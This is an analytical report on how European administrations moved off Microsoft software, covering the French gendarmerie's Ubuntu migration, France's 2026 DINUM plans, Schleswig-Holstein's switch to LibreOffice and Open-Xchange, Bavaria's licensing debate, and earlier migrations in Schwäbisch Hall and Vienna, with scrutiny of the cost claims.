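Local stations accepted OpenOffice because they needed a tool for writing up criminal cases more than they needed a word processor. Gendarmes record these cases on standard forms, and until then they had used Word macros that colleagues wrote in their spare time. The IT department recognised these volunteers as an official group, IC@RE, which rebuilt the forms. Guimard's team then promoted IC@RE, and OpenOffice came with it.

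Headquarters was harder to migrate because its staff relied on Excel macros that young conscripts with science degrees had written years before, and often nobody maintained them any longer. The department refused to rewrite them. Instead, it asked what each macro was for, built a national application where the need was real, and dropped the rest. Dumond contrasts this with Munich, which he says lost a huge amount of time and money trying to convert its macros with outside contractors.

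In 2006 the force replaced Internet Explorer with Firefox and Outlook with Thunderbird. The IT department allowed internet access only through Firefox, and Dumond says that within two weeks nobody was using Internet Explorer. Outlook's shared calendar was harder to replace because the administrative offices used it heavily. Its open-source replacement, OBM, covered most of the same functions but less smoothly.

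By then the gendarmerie's servers ran Debian, a version of Linux, and its technicians knew Linux better than Windows. When Microsoft released Windows Vista, the force had to either retrain people and buy more powerful computers or switch to another system. It chose Ubuntu, which is based on Debian and has a fixed support schedule. A 2007 study had identified 35 applications that a standard workstation needed, and the team sorted the force's software into programs that already worked on Ubuntu, those that could be made to work, and those that never would.

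The gendarmerie began by putting one Ubuntu computer on each local network, at the reception desk. A different gendarme sits there each day, so after a few weeks almost everyone at the station had used Linux. The force replaces a sixth of its computers every year, and from then on the new ones came with Ubuntu and often a better screen. Station commanders, whose machines were among the last to change, were eager to get theirs.

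*Le poste de travail du gendarme sous GNU/Linux Ubuntu* (2008) gives the gendarmerie's original schedule of 8,000 Linux computers in 2008 and all 70,000 by 2013. The force reached 5,000 in 2008. Mass deployment started only after more than a year of preparing tools to manage the computers remotely, and the total reached 35,000 at the end of 2012. The team left the hardest applications, those written for Windows, until last. After that work was done, and with support for Windows XP about to end, the force moved roughly 30,000 remaining computers to Linux in six months.

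For most people the change was small, because their programs stayed the same. Guimard joked in *Le logiciel libre en gendarmerie* that the two main differences between Windows XP and Ubuntu were the icons and the games. Staff had a day's training for the office suite and none for Linux. Dumond rates the result 4.5 out of 5 for users and remembers scores of about 4 in early surveys. He says satisfaction was higher in the stations than at headquarters, where some people still cannot do without Excel. He ran the project, so his rating is probably generous, but he admits that the force's own applications were not pretty and that users could not easily edit documents together.

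### Why it stayed cheap to maintain

PwC counted two internal developers at the gendarmerie, or one for about 40,000 computers, and more than ten in Munich, or one for fewer than 2,000. It attributed the difference to the gendarmerie's lightly modified Ubuntu and the size of its fleet.

Other evidence confirms that staying close to standard Ubuntu saved work. Between March and June 2013, the gendarmerie upgraded its Linux computers over the network to the next long-term version of Ubuntu, with the standard tool from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu. In Munich, such an update could take years. When new computers arrived with an Intel processor that the force's version of Ubuntu did not support, Canonical adapted a newer kernel, the core of the operating system, for the gendarmerie alone. The force dropped this kernel as soon as the next standard release included the fix.

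But PwC's figure is easy to misread. Two developers can be enough for the desktop because so much of the software runs on servers, where other people maintain it. Dumond had three people working full time on the migration, and Interoperable Europe describes a planning team of five to ten. Boget's agency now has about 530 staff at its centre, 100 more developers and about 200 people who run its 5,000 servers, though these also serve the police. The force also had its own programmers work on open-source projects it depended on, such as LemonLDAP, which handles the single login for all its web applications.

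Central control over equipment also did much to help the gendarmerie switch from Windows. One office buys the computers, and users who want a new program have to explain what they need to a central team, which looks for an open-source option first. Access rights follow automatically from personnel records. Dumond says the force can update every computer in under a day, and that technicians make far fewer visits to stations than they did with Windows.

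### What it saved

When the move to Ubuntu began, Interoperable Europe reported that the gendarmerie expected open-source software to save nearly €7 million a year. The migration had no separate budget because the force was buying new computers anyway. Dumond later said that total cost of ownership, which covers licences, hardware, staff and infrastructure, fell by 40% between 2008 and 2014. He gave this figure in September 2013, when it was partly a forecast, but repeated it in 2022 for the years up to 2015.

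Linux accounts for only part of that 40% saving. Dumond calls licences the tip of the iceberg and attributes much of the saving to smaller central teams and fewer on-site repairs. Guimard says the reorganisation that began before the move to Linux had already allowed the force to cut its IT staff by almost a third. A ministry that installed Linux but left each of its offices to run its own IT should expect to save much less.

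Boget gave the largest estimate, telling the inquiry that the force had avoided €534 million of spending since 2004 on workstations and the smartphones that gendarmes use on duty. That is about €24 million a year, more than three times the early estimate. The smartphones explain some of the gap, but he did not describe the calculation, and any figure for avoided spending depends on what the force would otherwise have bought and at what price. Tech Newsday quotes a saving of only €2 million a year, also without explanation. The force probably saved money, since it kept paying for the system for 20 years without reversing the move or running a second desktop of any size, but the amount is uncertain by a factor of several.

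### How much the chain of command explains

Boget said the force carried out the change with military rigour that was "perhaps a little abrupt". The director general could order OpenOffice installed on every computer, including those of officers who would have liked to keep Excel. Dumond tried to persuade the IT department's project teams that their software had to work on Ubuntu, and those he could not persuade had to comply anyway. A mayor of Munich could not have given such orders to twenty departments with their own IT units.

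The French tax administration, a civilian body with 95,000 staff, replaced Microsoft Office with LibreOffice. Its head of IT, Tomasz Blanc, told the same inquiry that staff rate the two as equivalent for ordinary work. So a large civilian office can change its word processor and keep the new one. But the tax administration still has Windows on its 110,000 to 115,000 computers. Blanc said that ten years ago some of its tools worked only on Windows. It has since replaced them, and in 2026 it was studying whether it could manage a Linux fleet as efficiently as it manages Windows. Specialist software had kept it from switching, as in Munich, and an order from the top would not have removed that obstacle.

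Voluntary migration can also work, at least on a small scale. Nicolas Vivant, who led the town of Fontaine's move to Linux, told Lecrivain and colleagues that nobody there got Linux without agreeing to it. About 10% of the town's 600 computers had switched after the first phases, and the town was still using Linux a year after he left. He thinks the gendarmerie's forced migration succeeded because it took its time, as he did, and that other forced migrations failed.

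The sequence of the gendarmerie's migration therefore probably mattered more than its military hierarchy. Most of the applications already ran on Linux by the time anyone gave an order about it. The hierarchy mattered most in moving the last 30,000 computers and in keeping the policy in place as directors changed. The migration also continued after the force moved from the defence ministry's supervision to the interior ministry's in 2009.

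The gendarmerie also kept its technical staff. Guimard recalls that when he arrived in 2001, Marc Boget, then a captain, headed the four-person team for the internal network. Twenty-five years later, Boget answered the inquiry's questions as a general. The gendarmerie alternates its technical officers between IT posts and police work, which Boget considers the best way to keep them from leaving for private employers who could pay them more.

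Secrecy also helped, if the officers' accounts are right. Guimard says Microsoft's representatives warned the director general that the project was bound to fail and denounced remarks he had supposedly made at a Linux fair, though he was away skiing that week. Defence inspectors audited the force after it was accused of not paying for its licences, and it proved that it had paid for 102% of them.

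Dumond says the force told Microsoft in 2008 that it was only testing one Ubuntu computer per local network. Three years later, he says, Microsoft's staff offered help with Windows 7 and learned that 30,000 machines had already switched to Ubuntu, making it too expensive to go back. Microsoft may have known sooner than his story suggests, because a colonel announced the full plan at a public conference in January 2008. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, had learned of the plan only two days before.

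### What the gendarmerie still buys

Boget said the force is not fully independent in routers, hardware and processors, or in some kinds of software whose open-source versions are not mature. He tries to buy from several suppliers so that none is indispensable. The force is finishing its move from Oracle's databases to the open-source PostgreSQL. It has a support contract with Canonical and used a proprietary product, Dynatrace, to measure how well applications responded for users.

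The remaining Windows computers are mostly for work where the gendarmerie can't choose the software. Forensic and scientific tools are sold in small markets, and their suppliers write only for Windows. In 2022, Chorus, the French state's finance program, also tied some users to Windows. The force had 5,000 Windows computers that year, and the number has fallen by almost four fifths in the four years since. Fewer than 2% of its workstations have Microsoft Office, according to the summary of the inquiry's final report in Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*. Unlike Munich, the gendarmerie never had to run two complete desktops side by side for long, because few of its computers still needed Windows.

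### The announcement of April 2026

On 8 April 2026 DINUM, the directorate that steers the French state's digital policy, held a seminar for ministries, public bodies and companies. Much of the press took DINUM's announcement as an order to abandon Windows. Tech Newsday wrote that France had "formally ordered all government ministries to replace Windows with Linux desktops". The Next Web ran a similar headline, *France orders all government ministries to ditch Windows for Linux*, but the article's opening paragraph describes only an order to write plans.

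In DINUM's press release, *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), only DINUM itself commits to leaving Windows for Linux. Each ministry, with its agencies, must write a plan by autumn to reduce its dependence on non-European suppliers. The plan has to cover workstations, collaboration tools, antivirus software, AI, databases, network equipment and virtualisation software such as VMware's. The release gives no budget and no date for leaving Windows, and it leaves the numerical target and timetable for later. A ministry could apparently comply with a plan that replaced its video calls and databases first and kept Windows for years.

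DINUM also has limited means of pushing them. Its director, Stéphanie Schaer, told the inquiry six days later that it has 250 staff and a budget of about €55 million, while the state spends €4.2 billion a year on digital technology. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 25* (2026), ministries do their own buying. They need DINUM's approval only for digital projects above €15 million, a threshold the state had just raised from €9 million, and for online software subscriptions above €2 million a year. When the inquiry's rapporteur asked whether a full assessment of the state's dependence existed, Schaer said officials were still consolidating the amounts. She promised a collective exit plan for the end of the year.

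DINUM's own move covers about 250 computers, roughly one for every 320 in the gendarmerie. *Souveraineté numérique* (yinqi, 2026), an article on a French Linux site, explains that the new system, Sécurix, is based on NixOS, a version of Linux that technicians configure with scripts so that every machine is set up identically. DINUM did not adopt the gendarmerie's system, although Tech Newsday called it the blueprint for the national rollout. yinqi also notes that DINUM keeps Sécurix's code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and wonders whether the plan will survive the next presidential campaign.

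The state has gone further with communication tools. In January 2026 it ordered its administrations to replace Microsoft Teams and Zoom with Visio, DINUM's own video service, by 2027. Visio reached almost 400,000 participants by April, four times as many as four months earlier, and the national health insurance fund is moving its 80,000 staff to Visio, the chat program Tchap and a file-transfer service. As with Munich's new server software, staff have no old documents to convert when they switch.

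### What has happened since

It is now autumn, and no ministry appears to have published its plan. Some may have sent theirs to DINUM privately, and the collective plan is not due until the end of December. But two of the clearest signs since April suggest that most ministries are still near the beginning.

On 22 October, the Court of Auditors, which examines the state's accounts, published a report on office software. According to Le Monde Informatique's summary, *La Cour des comptes veut accélérer la sortie de Microsoft* (2026), the state spent about €100 million on office and collaboration tools in 2025, including €61 million on licences, of which Microsoft received nearly 80%. The bill had risen by half in five years. The Court wants ministries to start moving to open-source software in 2027 and finish in three to four years. It estimates that installing open-source office suites across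 the state would save €30 million to €65 million a year.

That estimate does not include the cost of migrating, converting documents or adapting applications. The Court cites the gendarmerie and the tax administration as examples to follow. It rejects keeping Microsoft's programs in French data centres, because the supplier would still be an American company subject to American law.

In November the family benefits fund began moving 2,400 public self-service computers to Linux. Boero (2026), in *Les CAF de France passent à Linux, mais pas au logiciel libre*, points out that the system comes from IGEL and is not free software. The fund is replacing Windows with a system from another supplier whose code it does not control, so the number of Linux computers in the French state may come to overstate the state's independence.

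Blanc told the inquiry that changing a whole IT system to gain sovereignty takes about ten years. The Court's figure of three to four years covers only office and collaboration tools. The gendarmerie installed OpenOffice on its computers in about a year, but it had spent the previous two or three years moving its applications to the internal network. It did not deal with the last major programs that tied it to Windows until 2014.

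## Schleswig-Holstein: a whole state administration leaves Microsoft

Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state, had already moved its mail and most of its office work off Microsoft's programs by April 2026, when French ministries received their orders to write plans. The state has about 30,000 employees, including judges and police officers. Its cabinet made LibreOffice the standard office suite in April 2024, and the administration finished replacing its Microsoft mail system in October 2025. In September 2026 the State Chancellery, the premier's office, completed most of its move to Linux.

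### An order from parliament and a deadline from Microsoft

In 2017 a coalition of the conservative CDU, the Greens and the liberal FDP set out to replace Microsoft and similar suppliers completely, according to heise online's *Schleswig-Holstein drives forward the widespread use of open source*. Parliament wanted as many applications as possible to move to open source whenever the state changed them substantially or put them out to tender again. DigitalHub.SH, the state's innovation network, dates parliament's decision to 2020, but it must be a little older, because the government was already quoting it in March 2020 in Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein's *Nutzung von Open-Source-Software* (2020).

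Much of the move to open source on servers was done by then. Dataport, a public IT provider that several German states own jointly, ran about a third of its applications on open-source systems. Office computers had hardly changed. Across the states Dataport served, the only open-source programs in wide use on them were the Firefox browser and a media player.

In 2020 the government worried mainly that suppliers were starting to sell their software only together with their own data centres. An administration that accepted this could lose access to the program and to its own data at the same time. The government also cited the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that lets US authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. It made an environmental case too, citing a test in which a proprietary word processor used 3.5 times as much electricity as an open-source one.

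Dirk Schrödter, the CDU politician who has been digital minister since 2022, said in an interview for Capgemini's *Open source* that the question was at first mainly economic, and that security became important after Russia's attack on Ukraine. But the 2020 report had already put independence first, years before the state had any savings to announce, so the state did not invent that aim later to excuse disappointing costs.

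Microsoft set the timetable, as it had in Munich. It would end support for the state's version of Office on 14 October 2025, after which the state would have to buy new licences or use something else. The government planned to have LibreOffice on 80% of the administration's workstations by then and to test Linux in a laboratory by mid-2022. *German state moving 30,000 PCs to LibreOffice* reports that the cabinet made LibreOffice the standard in April 2024, after a pilot project and 18 months before support was due to end.

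### What replaced what

The programme covers nearly every layer of software on a civil servant's computer. The table combines the product list from Schrödter's 2025 slides, *Open Innovation and Open Source in Schleswig-Holstein*, with what he told Capgemini and what the state has announced since.

| Layer | Old product | Replacement | Progress by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | Microsoft Office | LibreOffice | Standard for all staff; Microsoft Office gone from nearly 80% of workstations outside the tax administration |
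| Mail and calendar | Exchange and Outlook | Open-Xchange and Thunderbird | Complete since October 2025 |
| Shared files | SharePoint | Nextcloud | In use |
| Video meetings | Several products | Jitsi Meet and OpenTalk | In use |
| Directory of users and access rights | Active Directory | Univention Nubus | Migration under way |
| Telephone system | A Deutsche Telekom service | OSKAR, an open-source system | In development in 2025 |
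| Operating system | Windows | Linux | Over 200 staff in the State Chancellery |

Dataport runs the new mail system in its own data centre and does the state's central IT purchasing. The state has replaced an American company with a provider that it partly owns and that is subject to German law. It also relies on several smaller firms, including Open-Xchange in Cologne, which develops the mail and calendar software, and Nextcloud, which develops the file-sharing program. In 2020 Dataport aimed to have at least two alternative suppliers for each component of a planned web-based workplace. Another firm could take over the code of an open-source product, but it would need people who know that code, and the state has not yet had to try this.

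Having the developers close at hand has helped with the calendar. When it slowed down in 2025, Open-Xchange agreed at the state's request to improve its software for all its customers. The state has had less success with notes. Nextcloud adds the functions officials miss on its own release schedule, and by December 2025 the government still had no dates for them.

### Thirty thousand, sixty thousand and eighty per cent

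Schleswig-Holstein's officials and the press use several totals to describe the size of the migration. The figure of 30,000 is the number of employees and also the number of office computers announced in 2024, or roughly one each. The state moved about 44,000 mailboxes, a higher number presumably because offices and courts have shared addresses as well as personal ones. Niemeyer (2026), in *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig*, gives 60,000 computers for the entire state administration. This probably includes second devices and machines that nobody uses as a main workstation, though the state has not published a breakdown. The 30,000 figure is the better base for estimating how many people have changed their office suite.

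In late 2025 Schrödter said the state had cancelled 80% of its Microsoft licences, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. The figure comes from the ministry and excludes the tax administration. Eighty per cent of 30,000 would be 24,000 workstations, but the true number must be lower if the 30,000 includes tax officials.

Schleswig-Holstein's results against its 2020 plan are mixed. The state reached about 80% almost exactly on schedule, but only by excluding the tax offices from the count. However, the plan required only that LibreOffice be installed, while the 80% counts workstations from which Microsoft Office has been removed, a harder standard that Munich never met.

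Kianusch Stender, an SPD member of the state parliament, accepted the 80% "on paper" but said that far fewer employees could work properly with the new programs. The ministry's figure counts removed licences, so it can't show whether that is true.

### The mail system slows down

The mail migration began in April 2025. Audriga, a Karlsruhe firm that specialises in such moves, worked with Dataport and Open-Xchange to copy each mailbox automatically, so that staff would find their old messages and appointments in the new system. The state decided against asking staff to sort through years of old calendar entries and against deleting them by date. This spared staff some work but meant copying a lot of data, because many appointments had files attached.

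By mid-September the team had moved more than 29,000 accounts and over nine million of an expected total of nearly 14 million calendar entries. In Staatskanzlei Schleswig-Holstein's *Migration der Landesverwaltung auf Open-Xchange* (2025), a letter to three parliamentary committees, Schrödter explained that the way Dataport and Open-Xchange had divided the data among the databases made the system too slow, especially when someone scheduled a meeting. He conceded that the delays had at times been unacceptable. Technicians rearranged the data in the evenings between 8 and 11 September. The state police had to wait to move because the same technicians were busy with the repair.

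Open-Xchange told the state that 220 million people used its products, including 160 million who used exactly the software the state had chosen, which gave Schrödter reason to think it was safe. But most of those people have private mailboxes with internet providers, which seldom contain years of shared meetings with documents attached, so the user count did not show that the software would suit the way a government works. Schrödter acknowledged that the planners had drawn on migrations that were comparable but not identical.

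*Open source migration*, from heise online, reports that judges complained they could not reach their mail at times, and that this affected urgent matters such as arrest applications and house searches. But Schrödter wrote in his letter that people could still send and receive messages in Thunderbird while the calendar was overloaded or under repair, because a separate component, Dovecot, handles mail. Both accounts can be true only if the judges were reading their mail in a browser, which depended on the slow part of the system, or if something else had also failed.

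The police union spoke of "chaos" in the interior ministry in August. Marit Hansen, the state's data protection commissioner, advised the government to slow down and coordinate with other states, but also warned against dependence on a monopoly. Wölbert's *Comment on the switch to open source* praises the programme overall but lists overtime, too little involvement of unions and employees, and a serious data protection mishap during the mailbox migration.

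At first Schrödter told staff that nobody learns to ride a bicycle by watching. Bernd Buchholz, an FDP member of parliament, called that a management style from the last century. Schrödter then apologised in a letter to all state employees, and Dataport put a larger team on the repairs. He did not slow the migration. The team finished at the start of October, a few days late, after moving over 100 million messages and calendar entries, according to heise online's *Schleswig-Holstein's e-mail systems converted to open source*.

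### The uses nobody had planned for

In October 2025 the authorities removed Office 2016, including the note-taking program OneNote, from most of their computers. The government had asked every ministry beforehand what it used OneNote for. Most people kept ordinary notes in it, but some had built elaborate records of complicated cases. The government chose Nextcloud's Collectives to replace OneNote for ordinary notes.

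*Ersatz von Microsoft OneNote durch die Nextcloud-Anwendung „Kollektive“* (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, 2025), the government's written answer to Buchholz, lists 55 exceptional licences for keeping elaborate records in OneNote. The interior ministry holds ten and the police authorities 45. The licences come with Office 2024, are valid until the end of 2026, and went only to offices that could show how they would manage without OneNote afterwards. The government said it had never meant to reproduce Microsoft's programs exactly, and that anyone documenting complex cases should use specialist software.

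The French gendarmerie was just as strict about Excel macros, but its IT department built replacements for the important ones. Schleswig-Holstein has left each office to work out its own move away from OneNote. Only 55 licences are involved, but police investigators hold them, and leaving them without a working tool would be a serious problem.

The larger obstacle is the remaining 20% of workstations, where a specialist application needs Word or Excel. Some of these applications open Word to produce a letter and stop working if it is missing. Schrödter's slides list such applications first among the obstacles, ahead of exchanging documents with other states and managing the change for staff. The finance ministers of the German states have set a separate timetable for the tax offices, so Schleswig-Holstein probably can't move them alone.

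Staff have had mixed feelings about the switch. Early in 2025 the services union Verdi said members complained of extra work and too little training, according to the computer magazine c't (2025). Schrödter points to training videos and to helpers who visited offices during the move. *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (ntv, 2026) reports that 49% of state employees rated the switch positively in October 2026, a year after the mail migration. The rest include people with no strong view, so the result does not mean that most are against it. It looks better than the result of Munich's 2015 survey, but that survey covered IT in general, and Munich's staff had used their new programs for longer.

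### Linux reaches the State Chancellery

The state replaced the operating system last. Early in 2025 it still had no date for the move to Linux. On 14 August 2026 Schrödter (2026) announced on Mastodon that the State Chancellery had started swapping its Windows computers for Linux ones that Monday. About six weeks after the start, at a Linux conference in Kiel on 19 September, he said the switch was largely complete, with over 200 employees on the new system, according to s3n🧩net's *Lesezeichen · Nachfolger von Windows*.

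Two hundred people are less than 1% of the state's employees, and about as many as DINUM plans to move in Paris. They work in the department of the minister, Schrödter, who already used Linux. Chancellery staff mostly write, read and attend meetings, which they could already do with LibreOffice, Thunderbird and a browser. The move is good evidence that the basic Linux workplace functions, but much weaker evidence that it would work in a court registry or a police station, where more of the work depends on specialist software.

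TAB, the German federal parliament's office for technology assessment, wrote in *Open source software in public administration* that even strategies as ambitious as Schleswig-Holstein's had not yet led to widespread or systematic use of open-source software. That is no longer true of the state's mail and word processing, but it is still true of its operating system.

The order of the steps still helps the state. Like the gendarmerie, it replaced the programs people use every day while keeping Windows, so staff who move to Linux will find the same office suite and mail program there. The state is also checking whether its specialist applications work with both LibreOffice and Linux. But it lacks the gendarmerie's head start with web applications, and it will have to maintain Windows and Linux together, as Munich did, until enough of the old programs run in a browser or on a remote server.

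### Does it pay for itself in seven months?

The ministry says the state saves more than €15 million a year in licence costs and needs €9 million of one-time spending in 2026 to convert workstations and develop the software further. It therefore claims that the investment pays for itself in less than a year. The arithmetic is correct, since €9 million divided by €15 million a year is 0.6 years, or about seven months, but the two figures are not comparable.

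The €9 million covers only 2026. By the end of 2025 the state had already introduced LibreOffice, moved nearly all its mail, trained its staff and paid for the repairs, and that earlier spending produced most of the €15 million. A fair calculation has to include it. It also has to subtract the yearly cost of the new system from the yearly saving:

payback in years = (9 + earlier spending) ÷ (15 − new yearly running costs), in millions of euros

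The state has not published what the earlier work cost or what support, development and extra staff cost each year. If, for illustration, these figures were €25 million and €5 million, the payback would take 3.4 years. That would still be a good investment for a system meant to last ten years or more, but a minister could not claim that it would pay for itself within months.

Schrödter told Capgemini that the state now spends on development and support contracts what it used to spend on licence fees. In 2020 the government warned that consulting and adaptation costs would replace some of the licence costs, and that open-source programs need more frequent updates and so slightly more staff to test them. It still expected the licence savings to outweigh these costs in the long run.

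The claimed saving of €15 million is also hard to interpret. In 2020 the government wrote that savings on Office licences alone could pay for a team of about 15 people. At roughly €100,000 a person, that is €1.5 million a year, a tenth of the present claim. The later figure covers more products and reflects higher prices. The state had also dropped Office and mail products from its main Microsoft contract years earlier, so the figure may compare its spending with the cost of a new contract it would have needed after October 2025, rather than with what it used to pay. In that case, avoiding the price rise is a real benefit, but the state's spending has not fallen by €15 million from the previous year.

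The state also still pays Microsoft. The tax offices and about a fifth of the other workstations keep Office. Almost every computer still ran Windows when the ministry announced savings on Windows licences, so it is unclear how it can already save on them. In late 2025 the ministry forecast a saving for the following year, but Schrödter later described the state to Capgemini as already saving the money.

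Lost working time is probably the largest omission. If each of the 30,000 employees lost one eight-hour day to the change, at €50 an hour, it would cost €12 million, more than the one-time budget for 2026. Staff described weeks of disruption, so one day each is not a high guess. A net saving over several years is still likely.

An auditor could settle much of this, but the state's audit office, the Landesrechnungshof Schleswig-Holstein, does not appear to have published an opinion on the migration. In its annual report, *Bemerkungen 2021* (2021), it found that the state's central IT purchasing needed improvement and told Dataport to sort out its cost accounting and price calculations. Dataport's prices are now a large part of what the new system costs. If Dataport could not work out its own costs properly, the state will have difficulty comparing them with Microsoft's.

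### Parties, elections and the next technology

When the FDP left the governing coalition in 2022, the CDU and the Greens kept the programme but dropped the aim of replacing Microsoft completely. Responsibility for the programme passed from a Green minister to a conservative one.

The opposition parties broadly support the switch but criticise how it is managed. The FDP helped to start the project, and Buchholz sat in the cabinet that began it, but the party has since criticised the way Schrödter runs it. On 24 September 2025, at the height of the mail trouble, parliament rejected an opposition motion and adopted an alternative from the CDU and the Greens, according to Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag (2025). Jan Kürschner of the Greens, who govern with the CDU, conceded that there had been friction but saw a chance to rethink old procedures instead of copying them.

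The next state election is due in spring 2027. No large party is campaigning for a return to Microsoft, so an outright reversal soon afterwards looks unlikely. But agreement among parties is weaker protection than it seems. Munich returned to Windows under a mayor from the same party as the mayor who had moved the city off it. The CDU has led Schleswig-Holstein's government since 2017, so the state has not yet had a premier who inherited the project.

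Returning to Microsoft would also be hard for email but easy for Word. The state no longer has an Exchange system and would have to move 44,000 mailboxes a second time. Most of its computers still run Windows, so a new government could bring back Word by buying licences. If the programme weakens, the most likely reason is that ministries keep asking for exceptions and the state keeps renewing them. The OneNote licences expire this month, and the government's decision on whether to extend them will be an early sign of whether this is happening.

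Since 2023 the state's employees have used proprietary language models on international platforms, so the administration was taking on a new foreign supplier while it removed an old one. Schrödter told Capgemini that a pilot called LLMoin will give 1,000 employees an assistant for drafting and document analysis that runs on European infrastructure. The pilot is small, but the state has noticed the problem before thousands of offices have built their routines around one model.

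### Two neighbours follow

Schleswig-Holstein wrote in 2020 that it could not convert German government's specialist applications alone, and it hoped other states would join and share the cost. Two of its neighbours have moved in that direction.

In July 2026 Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, the state to the east, announced that it would leave Microsoft for open-source software. Over 50,000 employees are to use the new systems in the long run, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mecklenburg-Vorpommern verabschiedet sich von Microsoft* (2026). The decision came less than three months before September's state election, so the next government will have to pay for most of the work. A second state of that size would give suppliers of specialist software a better reason to support LibreOffice and Linux, but so far the government has only announced the move.

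Hamburg, which co-owns Dataport, shows that an announcement may not lead to a change. The city wanted to leave Microsoft in 2020 and is now trying again, Mehammer (2026) reports in *Hamburg prøver igjen å bryte med Microsoft*. This time a possible alternative is openDesk, a package of open-source office programs put together by Germany's Centre for Digital Sovereignty. It includes Open-Xchange, the mail software that Schleswig-Holstein uses, so Hamburg could benefit from repairs its neighbour has already paid for. That may be the best argument for a second attempt, since in 2020 no German state had moved its whole mail system this way.

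### Why Bavaria would rather negotiate

Bavaria is considering the opposite course. In October 2025 a group of Bavarian IT companies protested in an open letter against what they understood to be a plan to buy Microsoft licences and cloud services for nearly €1 billion over five years. The purchase would cover about 270,000 state and municipal workplaces. Florian von Brunn, an SPD member of the Bavarian parliament, raised the criticisms in formal questions to the government.

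Bavaria's finance ministry wrote on 1 December 2025 that it had not made the decision reported in the headlines and that the reported figure did not come from the state, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *Intransparenz, Rechtsrisiken und Wertschöpfungsverlust bei der Microsoft-Beschaffung der Staatsregierung* (2026). No signed contract appears to have become public since.

Bavaria's case for a joint contract rests mainly on scale. Its authorities already use Microsoft products, and each has separately joined the terms that the federal interior ministry negotiated with the company. Bavaria's finance ministry wants to combine these agreements to get a better price. It also wants to review data protection and security once for everybody, so that each authority doesn't have to work out whether it may use Microsoft's cloud version of Office. Municipalities could use the result too, and their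 associations, which sit on the commission preparing the plan, welcome it. For a small town without its own developers, getting the software it already uses at a lower price may look safer than migrating.

These reasons for buying together would also apply to open-source support contracts. Von Brunn asked whether the government had compared the cost with open-source alternatives or with Schleswig-Holstein's approach. The ministry gave no comparison. It replied that its needs and costs were still to be worked out, but that open source was already part of its IT strategy.

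The critics' figure works out at about €740 a year per workplace, while Schleswig-Holstein claims to save about €500 per employee. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the Bavarian plan as the critics described it includes cloud services, and neither figure has been audited. Even so, the sums seem large enough to justify a proper comparison before Bavaria signs.

Bavaria may also be giving up some of its bargaining power. Munich got its discount from Microsoft by preparing to leave, whereas Bavaria is relying on the size of its order. When asked what it would do if legal or political restrictions made Microsoft's services unusable, the ministry said it would examine an exit strategy as part of its deliberations. It had no reliable estimate of what leaving would cost.

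## Other European migrations: which lasted and which did not

Schwäbisch Hall, a town of 36,000 people in south-west Germany, decided in 2001 to move its office computers to Linux, two years before Munich's council voted to do the same. The town was still using Linux in 2022. Like most other European administrations that tried to leave Microsoft, it got far less attention than Munich. Some of these attempts ended without any announcement.

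### A town that kept Linux

As in Munich, the end of support for Windows NT 4.0 forced the town to act, and new licences would have cost about €250,000 over two years, according to Interoperable Europe's *Open Source Case Study* (2012, originally from 2005). The town's computers were too weak for the newer Windows, and money was short. Mathias Waack, who took over the town's IT in 2020, told c't (2022) that a local building society had moved its payments elsewhere, which suddenly cut tax income.

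The IT department had 225 workplaces and 84 applications to move. It found Linux versions or substitutes for most of the programs that relied on a server. Programs it could not replace stayed on a central Windows server, and staff opened them from their Linux computers. The town therefore did not have to persuade its suppliers to write Linux software, but it never stopped using Windows entirely.

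Staff could try the new programs at home and had one or two days of training. Linux-Magazin reports that the mayor took a boxed copy of the software home one Friday and returned on Monday convinced that his staff could manage it, because his children had. He and his assistant were among the first to switch.

The town planned to finish by the end of 2004, and the case study called the migration a success in March 2005. But the last large department, planning and building, did not move until 2010. By 2011, 352 computers ran Linux, and Horst Bräuner, then head of IT, estimated that each saved about €350 in licence fees. The total is roughly €123,000, before subtracting the cost of the migration.

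The district authority in Schwäbisch Hall did not follow the town hall in switching to Linux. It had 730 computers and 274 specialist applications, exchanged a great deal of data with the state government, and could buy Microsoft Office at half price through a federal contract. Its head of IT did not rule out Linux but thought checking every application would be too much work. The town hall had a third as many applications, which probably made its decision easier.

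By 2022 the town hall had about 500 computers running open-source software, and Waack wanted to keep it because he considered Windows unsafe for citizens' data. But he said productivity suffered in places, mostly because the programs worked badly together. Staff could not drag a file into an email, many PDF forms would not open properly, and Microsoft documents still caused trouble in LibreOffice. Support cost about as much as it would for Windows. Waack said Schwäbisch Hall would have to return to Microsoft if neighbouring towns became much more productive.

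Waack was criticising a system he ran and wanted to keep, so his complaints carry more weight than a competitor's would. The town has also invested in keeping the system, choosing an open-source product in 2021 to replace its self-written software for managing user accounts. *Schwäbisch Hall*, a page by the supplier, Univention, reports that the 500 Linux computers connected to the new product without manual changes.

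### Vienna left the choice to its departments

Vienna's IT department published a study of the city's desktops in 2004, a year after Munich's vote. The department managed about 16,000 computers running 1,100 programs. Interoperable Europe's *Open Source Software Study* (2012) reports that 7,500 of the computers could switch to OpenOffice without much effort, and that 4,500 to 4,800 of those could also run Linux. The department expected Windows to stay on the rest for a long time. It recommended a gradual start in 2005, a second study in 2006 and a general decision in 2007.

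In July 2005 Vienna presented Wienux, its own version of Linux, and let departments choose whether to use it (Webster 2005, *Vienna Starts Desktop Linux Migration*). Few did, and by 2009 about 1,000 of the city's 32,000 administrative computers ran free software, according to Linux Magazine's *Top Secret*. The 32,000 total is double the 2004 figure, probably because it covers more of the city's offices.

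Vienna also moved about 700 kindergarten computers from Wienux to Windows Vista, because a program for children's language skills did not run on Linux. A reader's comment on the technology forum Slashdot put the cost at around €105,000 and blamed a test that worked only in Internet Explorer. That figure is unconfirmed, but even if it is right, the cost mattered less than the fact that one purchase by another department undid the city's largest group of Linux computers.

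The second study was ready by 2007 or 2008, but the city withheld it. A spokesman said it contained sensitive details that competitors must not see. After the council demanded publication, the city released a summary in December 2009. More than half of the city's office computers used software that had no ready Linux alternative, according to Kommune21's *Open-Source-Studie veröffentlicht* (2009). Vienna would keep both systems and set no date for the general decision it had promised for 2007. FSFE's *Position der Wiener Parteien zu Freier Software und Offenen Standards* objects that the council asked for the study and received four and a quarter pages.

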